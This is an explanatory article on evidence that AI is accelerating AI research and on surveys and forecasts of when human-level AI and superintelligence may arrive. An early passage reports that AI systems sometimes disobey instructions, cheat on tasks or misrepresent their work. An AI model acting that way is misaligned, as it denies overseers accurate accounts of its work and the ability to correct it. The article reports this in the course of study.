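METR found in its update that models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. But Chan and colleagues cite cases in which AI predicted more accurately than experts which ideas would work, or which next step was worth taking. In an early experiment, an automated system came up with research ideas, tested them and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference.

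AI systems still make mistakes that a person has to catch. According to Chan and colleagues, they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people solve in hours or days. Systems that do well on benchmarks also don't always make people more productive. METR's main public measurement is built from benchmark scores, and METR itself calls the link between those scores and broader ability uncertain.

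In the spring, Anthropic asked 18 of its researchers whether the early version of Mythos could replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Todd reports that one thought it already could, and four thought it would have a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Nobody had thought this possible for Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Entry-level researchers usually work on questions that someone else has chosen, so even a clear yes would show little about the model's judgement of what to work on.

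Weak judgement limits the speed-up less than one might expect while people still choose the experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. A laboratory can make up for mediocre ideas by testing ten where it used to test one. But every test uses computing power, and a laboratory with worse judgement will run short of computing power sooner.

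### A self-sustaining loop or a one-off gain?

The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before without AI doing the research, so a doubling is not in itself a sign of a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers introduced reasoning models and trained more by trial and error. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) credits reasoning models for an acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. But reasoning models alone don't explain the new doubling, because nearly all of METR's baseline period comes after the 2024 change.

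In May, Todd thought the jump in scores with Mythos was most likely a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its competitors, or the result of one unusually large training run. Newer unreleased models make a one-time jump less likely, and including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a one-time step and the trend had otherwise not changed.

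AI research could speed up lastingly without the speed-up becoming self-sustaining. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) checked each step of the self-sustaining loop against new evidence. Better models must provide more research labour, that labour must produce more research despite limited computing power, and that research must produce better models. Davidson found the link from better models to labour much stronger than he had thought. The pace of progress had also roughly doubled although computing power was growing no faster than before, and he took this to rule out the strictest view of how computing power limits research. A shortage of computing power could still slow research later, and he only slightly changed his view of how much a given amount of research improves models. He concluded that an intelligence explosion had become more likely but that it "still could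 go either way".

Measurements so far show a real speed-up at Anthropic, with AI now probably the main cause, but one year of faster progress is too short to show whether the speed-up sustains itself. Ideas get harder to find, so AI's help has to keep growing to hold the pace steady. Suppose Anthropic used to need twelve months to gain ten points on its index and now needs six. If AI kept making researchers ten times as productive but no more, the next ten points would take longer than six months, and the pace would drift back towards the old one. If the uplift grew just fast enough to offset the harder ideas, each ten points would keep taking six months. If the acceleration were self-sustaining, the next ten points would take perhaps four months and the ten after that three, without any faster growth in computing power.

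Timing those steps would therefore help, but only after several more generations of models. A quicker test would measure the loop's strength directly by giving similar research teams the same computing budget, with some using the newest model and others the one before. Comparing how much each group improved training would show how much more research progress a given gain in capability produces, and so whether r, the returns to research effort, is likely to be above 1. Unlike METR's abandoned comparison, this test would not require anyone to work without AI. Outsiders can't run it because they lack the unreleased models and the computing power. Anthropic could, and it already has estimates of its algorithmic progress, which are among the evidence it removed from METR's assessment.

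## How near do surveyed researchers think superintelligence is?

Surveyed AI researchers have mostly put human-level AI around the middle of this century. They have given superintelligence about a 10% chance of following within two years and a better than even chance within thirty. Their answers are getting old, because the largest survey took place in October 2023, before developers released reasoning models. Smaller groups surveyed since then have given typical dates for human-level AI from 2030 to 2050.

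### Asking about the gap directly

Researchers used to be much more doubtful. When Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972, the most common answer was that human-level AI was more than 50 years away. In a poll at a 2006 conference, 41% of respondents thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. Müller and Bostrom recount both polls in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which also reports their own survey from 2012 and 2013.

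The survey went to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 answered. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many doubted that progress would be easy. Another had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for human-level AI, and most of its members wanted researchers to aim directly at AGI. The other two groups were members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field.

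Müller and Bostrom asked when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 for the AGI group, 2048 for the philosophers, and 2050 for both the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors.

This survey also covered the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, which most surveys do not. Respondents assumed that human-level AI existed, then estimated the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within the next two years and within the next thirty. The overall median estimates were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty.

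The groups disagreed much more about this step than about the date of human-level AI. The median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI was 90% in the AGI group, 60% among the philosophers, 55% among the Greek researchers and 50% among the most-cited authors. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 answers, which pulled the overall figure up. Müller and Bostrom's summary is that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after human-level AI, but the median estimate among the most-cited authors was only an even chance.

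Nobody in this survey gave a date for superintelligence, and adding thirty years to 2040 doesn't produce one. Someone who gave both median answers would put the chance of superintelligence by 2070 at about 38% (0.5 × 0.75), plus the chance that human-level AI arrives after 2040 and superintelligence follows by 2070.

### Every task, or every job?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the largest survey to ask for such dates. In October 2023 the team wrote to more than 18,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied. A journal published the results two years later.

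The respondents' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (machines better and cheaper than people at every task) a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, whether or not anyone adopted it. In a similar 2022 survey of 738 researchers, the 50% date was 2060 (AI Impacts first reported it as 2059). The date had barely changed for six years, then moved thirteen years earlier within a year of ChatGPT's launch.

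Grace and colleagues arrived at 2047 by fitting a probability curve to each researcher's answers, averaging the curves and finding the year when the average reached 50%. That year is not the middle researcher's answer, and when opinion is divided, it can change a lot if a few people change their minds. If 49% of researchers were certain that human-level AI would arrive in 2035 and the rest were certain that it would arrive in 2100, the average would reach 50% in 2100. If two researchers in every hundred then switched to 2035, the date would move to 2035. Real answers are more spread out, so the date is steadier than in this example, but it still doesn't describe a typical opinion.

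A separate set of 774 respondents was asked about jobs instead of tasks. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116. That is 69 years later than the forecast for tasks, which is very odd, because jobs consist of tasks and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also had gaps of more than sixty years.

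Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and jobs produced different dates, but they point out two differences in the questionnaire. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before people in the jobs group gave a date for all occupations, they had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The second difference probably matters more, because someone who has just thought about a job that is very hard to automate is likely to give a later date than someone who thinks about "every task" in the abstract. Neither date is a better measure of what researchers believe.

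Even for the same question, the dates varied with the form of the answer. The combined date was 17 years away for respondents who named the year by which the chance would reach 50%, and 34 years away for those who gave the chance for set years, such as ten or twenty years ahead. That difference is larger than the shift between 2022 and 2023. The shift still seems real, because it also appears when comparing only people who answered the same version.

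### Do researchers expect an intelligence explosion?

Grace and colleagues asked about an intelligence explosion in three ways. In one, they asked respondents how likely it was that this argument, which some people have made, was "broadly correct": if AI does almost all research and development, each advance in AI will speed up technology in general and AI in particular, and in less than five years technological progress "could" become "more than an order of magnitude faster".

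In both surveys the median respondent chose "even chance", defined as 41% to 60%. The word "could" makes this result less informative, since a researcher might agree that the loop could make progress ten times as fast and still think it probably won't. The argument is also conditional on AI already doing nearly all research, so the answers don't indicate when that will happen.

The other questions were about the years after machines first beat people at every task. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technology would be advancing dramatically faster two years later, and an 80% chance thirty years later. For AI vastly better than people at all professions, the medians were 10% after two years and 60% after thirty. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median researcher did not expect an intelligence explosion overall, but took the possibility seriously.

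Researchers were more confident that technology would speed up than that superintelligence would follow. That makes sense if very many merely human-level machines could do a great deal of research.

The answers about superintelligence are also very similar to the earlier ones. Müller and Bostrom asked about a long step, from a machine that matches a typical person in most professions to one that greatly surpasses everyone. The step in the later surveys should have looked shorter, because it started from machines that already did every task better than human workers. But the median chance of completing it within two years was 10% both times, even though AI had changed a great deal in the eleven years between. Many respondents were probably giving a general impression that fast change is unlikely, without working through the definitions.

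### Smaller and newer panels

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey in 2025 about what automated AI research would lead to. They questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", so called because they had predicted world events unusually accurately in tournaments or on a public platform.

The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. METR measured progress by effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its methods need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. Progress would count as tripling in speed if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert gave this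 a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

METR then asked participants to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, close to the experts' median, which barely changed, to 20.5%. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to have been about how good AI would become at research. But with so few participants, one or two changed answers could move a median a lot, and on several questions the participants' answers differed by a factor of a thousand or more.

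The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about what would happen outside the laboratory. METR asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. A gap remained even when they assumed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. Some superforecasters doubted that such an acceleration would mean human-level AI, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit its effects.

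METR's later estimate for Anthropic, a doubling by October 2026, makes 8% look low, but it isn't conclusive because it covers one company and uses a different measure and a faster baseline.

The earliest median date comes from a yearly forecasting survey by the AI Futures Project, the group to which Lifland and his co-authors belong. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the 413 participants in the 2025 round had a median forecast of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Anyone could take part, and the participants are far from representative of researchers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them, in a deliberate simplification, as junior AI professionals who expect human-level AI by 2040 and fear that it could go terribly wrong.

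The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which began in June 2025. Its members include AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words to explain their answers.

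The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the panel's late-2025 forecasts about AI research and its effects on technology companies. The median expert expected the value of leading AI companies to rise from $14.2 million per employee to $20 million by 2030 and $32 million by 2040, which is growth of between 5% and 6% a year. The median forecast for the share of new hires at the top technology companies with at most a year's experience was 7.8% in 2040, close to today's 7%. These forecasts would be strange if the panel thought AI would replace most human researchers by then, so they suggest that its typical member did not expect a singularity before 2040.

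In a later round, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article about scoring AI forecasts. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. This definition is easier to meet than the 2023 survey's in that it excludes physical work and allows AI to cost more than a person, but it requires greater skill. The panel answered in April and May 2026. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

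| Survey | When asked | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Even chance of AI that does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | The same | Superintelligence within 2 years / 30 years after that | 10% / 75% |
| Grace and colleagues | 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Even chance of AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
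| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers (1,714 on this question) | The same | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 774 of the 2,778 | Even chance that machines could do every occupation | 2116 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Part of the 2,778 | AI vastly better at all professions within 2 years / 30 years after human-level AI | 10% / 60% |
| METR pilot | 2025 | 8 experts / 10 superforecasters | AI progress three times as fast before 2029 | 20% / 8% |
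| AI Futures Project | 2025 round | 413 volunteers | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| LEAP, reported by Lee | April–May 2026 | Expert panel | AI better than a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work | 2050 |

### A percentage that was not a probability

LEAP's panel considered several scenarios for 2030, including a "rapid" one in which AI does years of research in days or weeks. Each member estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario came closest to what had happened. The experts' average answer was 23%. This result, one of LEAP's best known, is easy to misread as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is how the Forecasting Research Institute first described it.

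The share of the panel expected to call progress rapid is a different quantity from the probability that progress will be rapid. Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so rapid that the whole panel calls it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Another is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid. Both would answer 23%, though the first thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance and the second thinks it has none. The two numbers are sure to match only if the panel will be unanimous.

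Asking about the panel's future verdict lets the institute check the answers in 2030 without judging for itself which scenario came true, but nobody can convert those answers back into probabilities. The institute changed the wording of its report in November 2025 after readers objected (see the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, 2025).

### Who answers, and what do they know?

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), political scientists Fisher and Severini criticise Bostrom's use of surveys in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom relied on expert opinion instead of the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil, but Fisher and Severini think many of the experts had probably absorbed those arguments. If so, the surveys gave an old belief "an air of scientific credibility" without adding any evidence for it. They also note that only 31% of the people contacted for Müller and Bostrom's survey replied, and that about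 68% of the replies came from people at conferences the two had organised or hosted.

This bias seems to have had little effect on the dates. The most-cited authors, most of whom probably didn't know Müller or Bostrom, gave 2050 instead of 2040. The thousands of researchers who answered in 2023 gave 2047, and only 7.6% of them had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. The objection is stronger against the claim that superintelligence would follow within thirty years, which the AGI group gave a 90% chance and the most-cited authors gave 50%.

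People who think the subject is foolish may not answer surveys about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". To find out whether others like him were missing, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three of them answered. Two expected human-level AI earlier than their group's median and one expected it later, but three answers are too few to draw a conclusion from.

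Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted responded. To limit bias, they offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague so that it would not mainly attract people with strong views about the future of AI. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and further checks showed no large bias, but the people who did not respond may still hold different opinions from those who did.

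Fisher and Severini also question whether AI researchers are the right experts. They argue that disagreements about the long-term future of AI come mostly from beliefs about history and how technology changes, which technical knowledge can't settle. Grace and colleagues partly agree, warning that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Knowing how to train a model helps someone judge what the next model might do, but it helps much less in judging whether factories, governments and markets would let superintelligence transform the world within a few years.

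Researchers also disagree more than any single date shows. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, the median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2040, but the average was 2081 because some people gave dates centuries away. Another 28 people, or 16.5%, said the chance would never reach 90% and were left out of the calculation. Opinions did not move closer together between 2022 and 2023. The combined forecast had a narrower margin of error in 2023 only because more people answered.

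Finally, people's answers depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. In surveys that ask for the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, the median AI researcher says 5% or 10%. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) instead asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The existential threat was not their main concern, as Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains. These results can both be true, since someone may give a disaster a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation. Although the second survey was published in 2026, Tech Brew (2025) points out that the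 researchers answered in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models.

### How accurate have they been?

On the questions that have already been answered, surveyed researchers predicted that progress would come later than it did, most clearly in mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem, which put both mathematical achievements in the 2040s at the earliest. AI was solving such problems by 2026, including the Navier–Stokes problem.

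The experts on LEAP made a similar mistake over a much shorter period. In late 2025, their median forecast for the best score on a set of very hard programming problems was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%. That meant solving five of only 15 problems, and a reader pointed out that earlier models had together solved three. The jump in ability was smaller than the percentages suggest, but GPT-5.2 still reached the score forecast for 2030 about five years early.

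Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters' good record on elections and wars evidently does not carry over to AI, at least when progress is very fast. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, though slightly. Todd found that events they predicted within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

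These misses are a reason to move the surveyed dates earlier, though they don't show by how much. AI has improved fastest on tasks with clear right answers, such as tests of programming and mathematics. A researcher could be badly wrong about those tests and still be right that AI will take decades to learn a surgeon's work or a scientist's judgement.

Accuracy over one year doesn't show who is right about the longer term. Participants in the 2025 forecasting survey predicted that year's test scores about right, and the AI Futures Project remarks that, read naively, this puts the world on track for human-level AI in 2030. But participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. Both groups could foresee the next year's scores while disagreeing about how much further AI had to go.

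## What dates do the latest forecasts give, and how are they made?

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes detailed forecasts of AI progress, predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, a milestone called top-expert-dominating AI. The group treats superintelligence as a higher milestone, at which AI is much better than the best humans at those tasks. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The group has changed its dates several times since April 2025, sometimes to earlier and sometimes to later, and publishes its reasons.

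### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional AI company. In the story, AI takes over the company's coding at the start of 2027, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. The five authors wrote the story one period at a time, working out each from the one before. They drew on existing trends, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than a hundred people, and made many specific predictions so that readers could check them later.

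*AI 2027* uses the year its writers thought most likely, which can be earlier than their even-chance date, the point by which the total probability reaches 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 16% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and less in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the total passes 50% only in 2030. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the co-authors, Daniel Kokotajlo's even-chance date for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. Some of the others had dates in the early 2030s. The post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would go more slowly.

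The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), a mathematical model, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo now gave an even chance of an "Automated Coder" by late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave the same chance by early 2032. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This is an easier standard to meet than that of a superhuman AI researcher, which must also choose and interpret experiments.

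In February 2026 the group compared the story with what had happened so far and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose only from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, compared with 85% in the story.

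Counting from April 2025, the takeoff in the story starts after 21 months, in January 2027, and ends after 33 months. At 65% of that pace, these periods become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

The 65% figure rises to 75% if every prediction is averaged separately, instead of grouping similar ones first. Progress in METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete, was either 104% or 66% of the predicted pace, depending on which of two curves it is compared with, because the graph the group published with the scenario contained an error. By July, more data had raised the overall figure to about 75%. At that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

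### The updates of April and August

Time horizons were also the main reason for the next change. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had improved its tests, and several new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the doubling time for time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

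Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, cutting the requirement to a third brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Roughly a third of the change in his forecast therefore came from his judgement of one model rather than from a measurement.

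That uncertainty about the requirement was one reason the group looked for other methods. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, pointed out that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, meaning how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the quantity they extrapolated was uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. The wait is then

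5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. All three numbers are guesses informed by evidence that conflicts. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4 in April, while METR's trial had suggested 1.04 to 1.2, a range METR thought too low. The staff surveys also implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. With an uplift of 4 and that doubling time, the wait is only about nine months.

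The group's third method extrapolated revenue. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group could therefore guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, convert that revenue into a capability level, and convert that level into a date. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. By November, revenue growth was slowing even though METR had found faster technical progress.

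The three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason for slightly more confidence. It is a weak reason, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results first, though Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his. Their overall forecasts for an Automated Coder still differed widely:

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
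|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's dates are later partly because he allows for mistakes in the model. The model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a slightly more demanding milestone, but he chose 2030 instead, which he now thinks was closer to the truth. Brendan Halstead similarly lowered the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

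The August update also corrected an assumption that had made takeoff too fast. In the old version, better training methods helped as soon as someone found them. In the new version, the company must train a new AI model before it benefits, so very fast takeoffs are less likely.

### The November forecast

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Lifland and colleagues released a new forecast five days later, warning that their hurried modelling might contain errors. They took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. Kokotajlo had also given only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

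They used several methods to produce a new date:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extension of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple growth model | Some time in 2027 |
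| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Research judgement, which the group calls "research taste", is skill at deciding which experiments to run. The straight-line method assumes that AI's judgement keeps improving at the recent rate until it is good enough for a superhuman AI researcher. This gives a date of July or September, depending on whether the forecasters use only their central estimates or allow for uncertainty. Assuming no further acceleration is cautious, but nobody measures research judgement well, especially on questions where a computer can't check the answer. The group also took some of the method's settings from its full model, so if that model is wrong, the straight-line forecast may be wrong too.

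For labour uplift, the forecasters extrapolated from the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report in polls. These are the least reliable of the numbers, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the forecast date too early. The method's other main fault, leaving out the effect of automation on the pace of progress, would make the date too late.

Anthropic's automation levels measure the share of the company's research and development that AI does with different amounts of supervision. This makes them more relevant to the forecast than a poll. But the steep rise covers only a few months at one company, and the last few per cent of the work may be much harder to automate than the first quarter. The extrapolation also leaves out any speed-up from automation.

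Another calculation assumes that each point on the capabilities index will keep adding more uplift than the one before, as seems to be happening now. This gives a date of December 2027 on the staff's own figures, or July 2027 if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago and all the speed-up has come since. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone are enough for an intelligence explosion.

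The full model includes the feedback from automation. The group normally runs it many times with different assumptions to see the spread of results. This time they kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, and half of these reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because growth had been slower in the remaining runs.

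This filtering uses METR's evidence directly, but it keeps the structure of a model that had just made a large error. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than 4% of runs had reached the required speed-up, and in those runs several assumptions happened to favour fast progress. Keeping only those runs amounts to assuming that this combination explains METR's evidence. A fault in the model's structure or a temporary burst of progress at Anthropic would also explain it, and might imply a much later date. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the error but reached no strong conclusion.

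The filter also treats 1.7 as more exact than it is. By the group's own method, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up implies an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4.

Most of the methods point to 2027, but they are not independent. Nearly all use data from Anthropic, and several depend on a single estimate by METR. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, adds that METR measured progress in AI research and so has no evidence about the step from there to superintelligence. The forecast for top-expert-dominating AI depends heavily on that step. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in September 2027, its successors would have less than four months left in 2027 to surpass experts in virtually every other field.

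The revisions so far look like this:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's even-chance date | Lifland's even-chance date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 (Automated Coder) | Early 2032 (Automated Coder) | Less early help expected from AI |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 (Automated Coder) | Mid-2030 (Automated Coder) | Faster growth in time horizons |
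| August 2026 | November 2027 (Automated Coder) | January 2030 (Automated Coder) | New methods and more data |
| November 2026 | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | METR's assessment |

The group lengthened its forecast in 2025 largely because it expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. METR's estimate contradicts that assumption, so a large change in November was reasonable. But Lifland's date for a harder milestone is now more than two years earlier than his August date for an easier one. The forecasts moved this far in three months, and they could move back as quickly if Anthropic's next few models improved at the old pace.

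### What other forecasters expect

Some people outside the group also changed their minds that autumn, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Early in 2026, he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and that a great deal of progress will then happen in a single year. Besides METR's assessment, he cites how much OpenAI's researchers now rely on AI. Over the summer, the top tenth of them by usage went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to more than $7,000. This increase shows strong demand for the tools but doesn't measure how much they speed up research.

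Patel doesn't think today's models are close to doing all office work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he agrees that they lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. His forecast therefore depends on automated research to supply these abilities. Kokotajlo likewise told Patel that such limitations would "melt away relatively quickly" once progress accelerated.

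Paul Christiano, who once predicted a slow takeoff, now gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He describes superintelligent systems as "much better than humans at almost everything" (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), a higher standard than matching the best experts. His estimate is close to the lower end of the AI Futures Project's range, so the two forecasts differ less than their tone suggests.

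Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He thinks shorter timelines are right but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He also argues that METR mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying for months, so anyone who greatly changed their forecast in November should have done so earlier. Small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can greatly change the date, which is one reason he wants plans that work whether or not superintelligence comes in 2027.

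Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion within about three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), both agree that even the lower figure is high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil gives full automation a 50% chance by 2040, so he considers an explosion before 2030 quite possible but still expects a much longer wait.

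In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government in an official forecast that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's definition, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and explains why its author is sceptical of the forecast. The forecast period has begun, so this is one of the few predictions about human-level AI that people can check soon.

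| Forecaster | What must happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, without a slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, without a slowdown |
| Christiano | AI is much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 by November 2027, without a slowdown |
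| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Software-driven intelligence explosion | 10–20% within about three years |
| Erdil | Full automation | Even chance by 2040 |

All of these dates are earlier than 2050, the date the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave in April and May. Public predictions usually lean towards early dates, which probably explains part of the difference. The panel also answered before METR's assessment and most of the year's results in mathematics.

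### Is mathematics a preview of AI research?

Patel changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. He points out that in 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Early in 2026 they solved open problems that perhaps no human had seriously attempted, and later that year OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research will follow the same pattern.

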